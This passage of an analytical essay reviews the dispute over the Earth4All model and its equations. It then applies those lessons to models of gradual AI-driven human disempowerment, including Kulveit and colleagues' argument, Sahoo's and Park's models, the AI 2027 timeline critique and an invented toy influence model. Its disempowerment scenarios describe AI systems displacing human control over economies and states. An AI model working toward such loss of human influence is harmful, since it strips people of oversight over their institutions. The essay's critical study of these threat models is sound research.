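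Their main charge was that "forcing functions" determine the results. By this they meant that the modelers set values for 1980 and 2100 and the program draws a smooth path between them, whatever happens in the rest of the model. They also wrote that the code contains none of the five turnarounds the book recommends.

Randers answered within ten days in *Jorgen Randers response to A scientific review of the Earth4All "model"* (2024). He described the quarrel as a "religious" war between schools of system dynamics, one that tries to explain general patterns and one that wants a numerical fit to data. This doesn't describe the review very well. The review did ask for tests against independent data, but it criticized the model's structure far more, for missing stocks, feedback loops and balances of mass and energy.

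The modeling team followed in February with a longer document, which Earth4All (2024) published as answers to frequently asked questions. The team preferred the word "guidelines" to "forcing functions". It wrote that many of the disputed curves make births, energy use and other quantities depend on output per head, as they did from 1980 to 2020, and that the values preset for 2100 are the policies it wanted to explore.

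The supplement makes it possible to check many of the disputed points:

| Objection in the review | Answer | What the equations contain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies before 60 | True, but it hardly affects long-term trends | Deaths occur only in the oldest of four age groups |
| More people have jobs than are of working age | This never happens in the team's runs | Working age ends at a pension age that rises with life expectancy |
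| A shorter childbearing period makes the population larger | Changing that number alone makes no sense | Yearly births = women aged 20 to 40 × children per woman ÷ 20 years |
| There is no climate model and no carbon balance | The newer regional model has consistent stocks of carbon and heat | Stocks of greenhouse gases and heat, but carbon vanishes once it leaves the air |
| Food supply doesn't affect births or deaths | True, by design | No such link |
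| There are no natural resources | Resources won't be the main problem before 2100 | No stock of fuels, metals or other materials |

The disagreement over jobs is probably about how to define the workforce. The reviewers' graph compares the number of workers with the population aged 20 to 60. The code also counts older people, and its pension age is about 72 when life expectancy is 80. The reviewers' choice is understandable, since even the 2025 paper describes the potential workforce as people aged 20 to 60.

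The Earth4All team had the better argument on childbearing. The reviewers asked why the team hadn't used World3's population sector, but that sector behaves in the same way as Earth4All's.

The reviewers also ran the model past 2100, and the number of people aged 20 to 40 eventually fell below zero. Randers replied that it is meaningless to run a model of the next 40 to 80 years for several centuries. His objection is fair for forecasts, but a negative number of people at any date is a fault in the model's structure.

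### Which values the team preset

The charge about forcing functions is too broad. Fertility isn't preset when it depends on output per head, which in turn depends on other parts of the model. The smoothing functions that the reviewers disliked aren't a way of faking results either. As the team pointed out, each one is a small stock, because it moves a value part of the way toward its target at every step.

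Other parts of the model fit the reviewers' description exactly. Nuclear capacity, the effect of each extra unit of carbon dioxide on the climate, and the warming from some other gases are all fixed functions of the year. Productivity growth, which matters far more to the economy, is assumed to be 1 percent a year, apart from a few corrections. The supplement describes it as "mainly set exogenously", meaning from outside the model.

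Births are the clearest example. The supplement says that the team "slightly modified" fertility and mortality to bring the model closer to a middle-of-the-road scenario that many climate researchers use. In the equations, a multiplier on the number of children people want rises in a straight line from 1 in 2022 to 1.6 in 2100. At an output of 30,000 dollars per person, the curve that the team based on past behavior gives about 1.05 children per woman, which the multiplier raises to 1.68 by 2100. A 60 percent increase isn't slight, and it overrides the guideline that the team had defended as evidence-based.

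The team conceded a similar point about productivity. From 2022, Too Little Too Late adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, again to match that scenario. In February 2024 the team called this an unfortunate choice, but the extra growth is still in the supplement to the 2025 paper. It makes productivity about 26 percent higher by 2100 (1.013^78 ÷ 1.01^78), before the corrections.

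The team also cited a link from government spending to technical progress as evidence that the model has real feedback. In the printed equation, that link affects only the extra 0.3 points, so it has no effect before 2022 and very little afterward.

### Are the policies in the code?

The reviewers were wrong to write that the turnarounds "have no representation" in the model. The supplement lists 22 settings for them, and most differ between the two scenarios. But several of these settings specify the result of a policy rather than the policy itself.

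Women's empowerment is the best example. The book recommends better education, health care and opportunities for women. The code represents this by lowering the number of children people want by up to 20 percent and raising taxes. It has no variable for schooling, and it counts women as half of the adults of childbearing age. The model can therefore show what lower fertility would do, but not whether the recommended policies would lower it, or by how much.

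The poverty turnaround is closer to an actual policy. The reviewers dismissed it as handouts and printed money, while the team said it relies mostly on economic growth, along with redistribution. The equations add investment worth 1 percent of output in the private sector and another 1 percent in the public sector. This money builds productive capacity, so "handouts" is the wrong word. But the variable's name includes "off-balance-sheet", and the equations add nothing to taxes or government debt to pay for the investment, so the reviewers were right to ask where the money comes from.

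Stoknes and colleagues are more open about this than the team was in 2024. They call the turnarounds exogenous in their abstract, and in the supplement they describe the process of policy change as "only partly endogenised". They also state there that the model assumes no structural change if output falls for a long time. This assumption is a serious limitation for a model descended from World3, and it partly revives the Sussex group's complaint about comparisons between rich and poor countries. Earth4All's data do follow regions over 40 years, but nearly all come from growing economies.

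Resources differ from the other omissions because Randers had a reason for leaving them out. He argued that raw materials cost only a small share of world output and that producers will find more of them or use substitutes. Nordhaus had made much the same argument against World2 in 1973. The reviewers think metals will limit the spread of renewable energy, and they put the ceiling for solar power at about 2,500 gigawatts. The world had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024 and was adding several hundred a year, so it should be clear very soon whether their estimate holds.

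### What the model was for

Randers mainly argued that the criticism didn't matter to the book. He wrote that "the model is not the source of the message" but only a tool that supports consistent thinking. He added that the book's text was essentially complete before the team generated the scenarios. The team agreed that nobody needs a model to defend the five turnarounds.

This is true in one respect. If a modeler defines wellbeing so that it falls with inequality and warming, policies that reduce both will raise it unless their other effects lower it by more. The model can only add an estimate of how large these effects are, and that estimate depends on the constants.

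The project has sometimes claimed more for its model. Randers and Collste wrote in 2022 that it could "generate forecasts" for the variables they cared about, whereas in 2024 Randers denied that it could predict the future. A 2025 Earth4All press release, *Human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100*, presented the model as "the scientific basis" for the book's analysis and recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Randers, who designed and programmed the model. Another Earth4All release, *New study sheds light on long-term links between environmental and socio-economic sustainability*, covers a paper by Callegari, Collste and Feder and uses the verb "predicts" for a simulated decline in productivity and wellbeing. The modelers of 1972 were just as inconsistent about World3.

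Randers also challenged the reviewers to build their own model and show that it invalidated the book's message, much as Forrester had challenged his critics in 1971. A rival model would be useful, but critics don't need one to show that a calculation doesn't support a conclusion. And if the message doesn't depend on a model, it is unclear how another model could invalidate it.

### Fifty years of better access

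Critics of Earth4All had a much easier job than critics of World3 because anyone could download the full equations when the book came out. The reviewers ran the model in two programs and got the same results. The project's website now carries their review alongside both replies. The project team pointed out that World7, a model Sverdrup's group works with, isn't open in this way.

Publishing the equations also lets people outside the dispute find mistakes. For example, the printed equation for carbon dioxide in the air counts the carbon dioxide from methane decay twice. With the model's 1980 figures, the error is about 0.9 billion tons a year, which is small compared with total emissions and easy to correct.

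The outside review of Earth4All arrived 16 months after the book, about as long as the Sussex group had taken with World3. The peer-reviewed paper took almost three years. Earth4All's code is open, but its numbers are not fully explained. The supplement gives a value and usually a unit for each constant but seldom a reason, whereas World3's technical report gave reasons for many of its choices.

Next to the two curves that determine trust, the reviewers wrote, "Where do they come from?" Cole and Curnow had earlier asked the same question about World3's links between industry, pollution and farming. Neither Randers nor the team answered it in 2024, and the 2025 paper gives evidence for the direction of the effects but not for their size.

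The size of the warming constant can determine whether Earth4All's wellbeing index rises or falls. Suppose incomes and public spending grow by half while warming goes from 1.35 to 2.2 degrees, and nothing else in the index changes. Wellbeing falls by 43 percent with the model's constant of 0.58, but rises by 9 percent with half that constant. Nobody has measured the index in the real world, so past data cannot show which constant is closer to the truth.

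## What the episode shows for models of AI-driven disempowerment

Trust and social tension, the disputed soft variables in Earth4All, are also central to a newer worry about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over the work that gives people that influence. A model of this process would need many curves like those in World3 and Earth4All, but there would be less data to base them on.

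### The argument and its missing numbers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known case that AI-driven disempowerment could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, buying and striking. The second is that the systems can't run without human labor and thought, so a government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing its taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

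If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it, and people lose both kinds of control. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The losses also spread, because companies can use economic power to gain political influence, then use that influence to gain more economic power. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

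A modeler would have to put numbers on each of these steps:

| Step in the argument | Quantity with a measured series | Quantity without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human work | Labor's share of output | AI's share of output |
| People steer the economy less | Consumer spending | Share of business decisions that AI makes |
| States need citizens less and serve them less | Tax revenue | How far a state's conduct depends on needing its citizens |
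| Culture serves people less | None | Share of popular content that AI makes; how well culture serves people |
| Losses in one system cause losses in another | None | Strength of each link |
| The loss becomes irreversible | None | The point of no return |

The economic data are good. American workers have received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70 percent. For much of what isn't economic, Kulveit and colleagues list measures that someone would still have to develop, such as the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. They also list the tipping points as an open research question.

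Even labor's share is a doubtful proxy for influence. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages can rise while labor's share falls. If output doubles and labor's share drops from 60 to 40 percent, workers earn a third more in total (2 × 40 ÷ 60 = 1.33). Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but command a smaller part of the economy. A model needs separate variables for this and for absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

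Their evidence about states comes partly from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and depend less on taxpayers. *Resolving the automation paradox* mentions Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund for its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example shows that oil wealth alone doesn't destroy a democracy, but it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing taxpayers.

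### The models so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a fully specified simulation of society-wide disempowerment. The closest attempt is by Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work. The main variable is people's capacity to challenge what such systems recommend:

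next year's capacity = capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo says delegation depends on institutions' capacity and on how much AI systems amplify outrage, but gives no formula for it and no value for the threshold below which institutions can't recover. If institutions delegate every decision and never use their capacity, that capacity falls by 17 percent a year. It would reach a threshold of one half in about 4 years and a threshold of one tenth in about 12.

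Sahoo tested three pairs of values for the two rates, got a point of no return after 8 to 50 years, and concluded that one exists whatever the parameters. But this follows from the equation, which has no term that can raise capacity, so capacity will fall below any threshold as long as institutions keep delegating at a steady rate. For the same reason, the printed equation can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under a full set of reforms.

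Some of the many citations for the two rates don't support the numbers. Sahoo uses a measured loss of 10 to 15 percent a month to support a rate of 10 to 15 percent a year, although a monthly loss of that size would compound to 72 to 86 percent a year. Another figure supposedly comes from a 1989 book that tracked the privatization of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. The historical test puts US federal spending on prevention in 2007 at 150 billion dollars, or about 86 percent of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was more than 2.5 trillion dollars.

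Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do print complete equations, but their model covers human skill, not influence over society:

change in skill = learning rate × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × (1 − delegation) − forgetting rate × skill × delegation

People with almost no skill learn very slowly in this model because the factor (skill + 0.01) is close to zero, which makes the loss of skill nearly irreversible. When Park and colleagues raised the 0.01 to 0.25, recovery took 28 time units instead of 78. In their simulations, skill also drops steeply once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert human ability.

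Park and colleagues fitted their model to the average mathematics scores from seven rounds of an international school test. The model explained 92 percent of the variation, compared with 88 percent for a logistic curve and 82 percent for a straight line. The logistic curve and the straight line imply a gradual decline instead of a sudden one, and seven data points are too few to tell which is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold.

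Other models also cover only part of the process. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, link two kinds of human intelligence to machine capability. The model's stable state can disappear or give way to lasting cycles, depending on the parameters. They call irreversible decline a modeling hypothesis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the path from lost jobs to lost autonomy as a flowchart. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look for disempowerment in real use of AI assistants. Their work is closer to data but concerns individuals.

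*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labor income, including the "wages" of AI, and assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. If AI does half the work and human and AI wages have the same maximum, people's share is 61 percent when the constant that sets how fast human wages fall is 1, and 8 percent when it is 5. The definition leaves out the power people get from owning things or voting.

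### The dispute over AI 2027

AI forecasters have already argued publicly over an assumed curve, though the dispute was about when AI will reach a certain ability, not whether people will lose influence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a story about very rapid AI progress, along with a model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. The model extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. One version assumes superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

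The choice of curve can matter more than the starting data. Take an invented case in which the first doubling takes 5 months:

| | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 1,024 hours | 50 months | 33 months |
| From 4 minutes to 1,024 hours | 70 months | 39 months |
| To tasks of unlimited length | Never | 50 months |

Starting from tasks a sixteenth as long delays the first forecast by 20 months but the second by only 6. The second curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting length.

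The blogger titotal went through the model's assumptions and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). Much of the criticism was about the superexponential curve. Lifland had released an updated model earlier that month, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most. Lifland also checked the critique for factual errors before it came out.

The forecasters admitted a few mistakes and paid titotal $500. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they had conceptual reasons for thinking growth might be superexponential. They also argued that publishing the least bad model available shows people where a forecast comes from and lets others improve it. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar view, although its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying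 out the code.

Neither side could settle the question with past data, because a curve that is about to bend upward can look like an ordinary exponential until it does. World3's pollution table has the same problem. Unlike World3's first readers, readers of *AI 2027* could change the disputed assumption themselves within weeks.

### A toy model of influence

A very small model can show how far such choices matter for disempowerment. All its numbers are invented. H is people's influence over society, from 0 for none to 1 for full influence, and A is the share of work that AI does. Each year people lose a fraction e of their influence and regain 2 percent of what they lack:

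change in H = 0.02 × (1 − H) − e × H

The erosion rate e comes from a table function. Here are two candidates:

| A | e, steep table | e, gentle table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

H stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at H = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + e). With AI doing 20 percent of the work, H levels off at 0.91 under both tables. At 80 percent, it levels off at 0.33 under the steep table and 0.67 under the gentle one.

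The recovery rule is a guess too. Perhaps people can regain influence only by using what they have left, such as votes, strikes or senior jobs. Recovery is then 0.02 × H × (1 − H), and H settles at 1 − e ÷ 0.02, or falls toward 0 if e is 0.02 or more. Suppose H starts at 0.9 and AI's share of work suddenly rises to 80 percent:

| Recovery rule | Erosion table | H after 10 years | H after 50 years | H in the end |
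|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't need existing influence | Gentle | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't need existing influence | Steep | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Needs existing influence | Gentle | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Needs existing influence | Steep | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0 |

If AI now does less than 20 percent of the work, today's data can't distinguish the two tables, because they are identical up to that point. The recovery rules also give nearly the same result in that range (0.91 against 0.90), and nobody could measure a soft variable precisely enough to tell them apart. Ten years after the jump, good data would show which table is right but not which recovery rule is, even though under the steep table that rule determines whether people end up with a third of full influence or none.

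For disempowerment to be permanent, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it, so a low H is not enough. If AI's share of work fell back to 20 percent after 50 years under the steep table, H would return to 0.8 under either rule, in about 73 years if recovery doesn't need existing influence and about 181 if it does. Permanence therefore depends on whether people with little influence could still reduce AI's share, and the toy model has no equation for that.

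### Publishing the equations and grading the evidence

A team that models disempowerment should release its equations, tables and code on the same day as its conclusions. World3's equations came out two years after its conclusions, while Earth4All's were available at once, and outsiders have found errors in them. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that people get thoughtful criticism by posting a wrong answer at length. But the release has to be complete, and Sahoo left out the delegation function, which is the part that most needs testing.

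The team should also grade the evidence for every link, as Heath and colleagues did for World3's inputs when they set wider error ranges for values with fewer sources. Counting sources isn't enough, since Sahoo has plenty. It would be more useful to give each link separate grades for its direction, its size under observed conditions, and its shape beyond them. For the link between a state's need for taxpayers and its treatment of them, rentier states offer some evidence of direction, little of size, and none of how the link would behave in a country where AI does 80 percent of the work. Earth4All's trust curves would get similar grades.

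### Varying curves and structure together

Vermeulen and de Jongh avoided World3's collapse by changing three parameters together, and even a million later runs did not test its equations. The toy model shows why a tester should change curves and equations together. The final H is zero only with both the steep table and the second recovery rule. Changing the table under the first rule moves the final H between 0.33 and 0.67, and changing the rule with the gentle table moves it between 0.50 and 0.67. A tester who changed only the table under the first rule might conclude that people always keep at least a third of their influence.

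*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, tracks how much of a highly automated economy's output goes to the owners of AI as rent. With a fixed markup on AI's price, their share settles near an eighth. If AI's pricing power grows with automation, the share is about a quarter, and if AI-based production instead takes over more of the economy, it is about a fifth. Adding the two increases would give a share of about a third, but when both effects operate together, the share is close to half. Sahoo varied two rates and kept the equation, and that kind of test is the least likely to change the outcome.

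### People who resist

Marie Jahoda complained in 1973 that World3 left out people who notice harm and respond to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes almost the same complaint about Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. He argues that in this scenario all the feedback makes the danger worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He instead expects people to organize for and against AI, and countries to take different paths, so trends could branch or reverse.

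This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons it might fail. If governments tax AI companies and pay citizens an income, for example, citizens come to depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. Limits on AI also cost money, which gives companies a reason to get around them. These arguments explain how resistance could fail, but they aren't evidence of how often it will.

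A model should therefore include resistance and let users make it strong, weak or harmful. It should also include delays in noticing and acting. In the toy model, with the steep table and the first recovery rule, H falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in about 7 years. If people notice only then and need 20 more years to act, H will have fallen to 0.44 by the time they do. Under the second rule it would be even lower, and people might lack the influence to act at all.

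### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

When researchers refitted World3 to newer data, its predicted collapse kept moving later, and they could choose among several proxies for pollution. A disempowerment model would be even easier to adjust after a failed prediction, because most of its variables have no agreed proxy. Before the data come in, its builders should choose the proxies, fix the parameters and state which results would count against the model.

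Wages would be a poor test because they could rise today whether or not disempowerment is under way. In an illustrative chart by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. A better test would compare countries or industries where AI takes over work early with similar ones where it does so later. If citizens or workers in the early group keep their influence over decisions for years after AI has taken over most of the work, that would count against a steep erosion table. The modeler would have to state beforehand how much influence they expect people to lose and by when.

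Park and colleagues name two tests for their own model: whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether it fails to recover after people stop using AI. Researchers could run the second test fairly soon, with small groups. The results would help inform the toy model's recovery rule, though a surgeon relearning a procedure is only loosely comparable to a public regaining control of its government.

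Finally, modelers should claim only the results that hold up under such tests. The World3 team went further when it wrote that growth would "certainly" stop within a century. In all four versions of the toy model, people have less influence when AI does 80 percent of the work than when it does 20 percent. Even this result is weak, because both erosion tables slope upward by assumption. Solow made the same complaint about the doomsday models. The toy model supports the conditional claim that people could lose nearly all their influence if erosion is steep and recovery depends on existing influence. It doesn't support a date or a probability for that loss.

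By this standard, Sahoo claims far too much in writing that the timeline varies with the parameters but the endpoint doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues mostly write that disempowerment "could" happen, but their summary says it "would be global and permanent", which takes for granted that there would be no recovery.

### Whether to build such a model at all

There is a good case for describing disempowerment in words rather than numbers. Influence has no unit, and a single index of it would hide cases where people lose their jobs but keep their votes. A chart of H falling to 0.21 would look like a measurement, and newspapers and ministers would probably quote the number without the guesses behind it. Kulveit and colleagues also make their argument clearly enough without equations.

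A forecast of this kind could help bring about what it predicts. Jedlička cites the case of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, in which people who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it. A widely quoted model that showed human influence vanishing by some date might persuade people that there is no point in learning, organizing or voting. Jahoda feared that *The Limits to Growth* would have a similar effect.

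The reply is that the verbal argument already depends on these assumptions but leaves them unstated. Anyone who says that losses reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them is making a claim about how strong erosion is relative to recovery. In the toy model, two reasonable versions of that claim lead to quite different outcomes. Donella Meadows defended World3's guesses in much the same way.

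This reply seems right for small models that researchers use to decide what to measure. In the toy model, the most valuable finding would be whether people regain influence faster when they already have more of it, and historians could look for that in past struggles over voting rights or unions. The reply is much weaker for a large global model that gives dates, because nobody could trace its results to a few guesses, and most of its readers would want an answer.

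### Where the comparison with World3 fails

The core of World3 was physical stocks such as people and farmland, which have to balance from year to year. Influence doesn't have to balance, since a new voting right can give some people influence without taking an equal amount from anyone else, and a badly run state can leave everyone with less. Checking whether the totals add up therefore wouldn't reveal an error in the rate at which influence erodes.

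The World3 team could also compare its output with 70 years of history, and later researchers had another 50 years of data. Capable general-purpose AI has existed for only a few years, and nobody measured H before that. Records of elections, strikes and wages go back much further, but they come from societies that depended on human labor, the condition that would change.

World3 also had the advantage that its results kept the same general shape, because it modeled growing use of a fixed stock. No similar constraint forces H to zero. In the toy model, H ends anywhere from zero to two thirds of full influence, so a modeler couldn't defend the results by saying that their general shape is right even if the dates are doubtful.

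Models of AI-driven disempowerment are easier to test than World3 in one respect. Nobody could test World3 on a second world economy, but many countries, companies and professions are adopting AI at different speeds. Researchers can follow the same places over time, before and after AI takes over much of the work. The Sussex group found that World3's comparisons between rich and poor countries lacked this kind of evidence. Researchers would need to start collecting the data soon, while people still do most of the work in some places.
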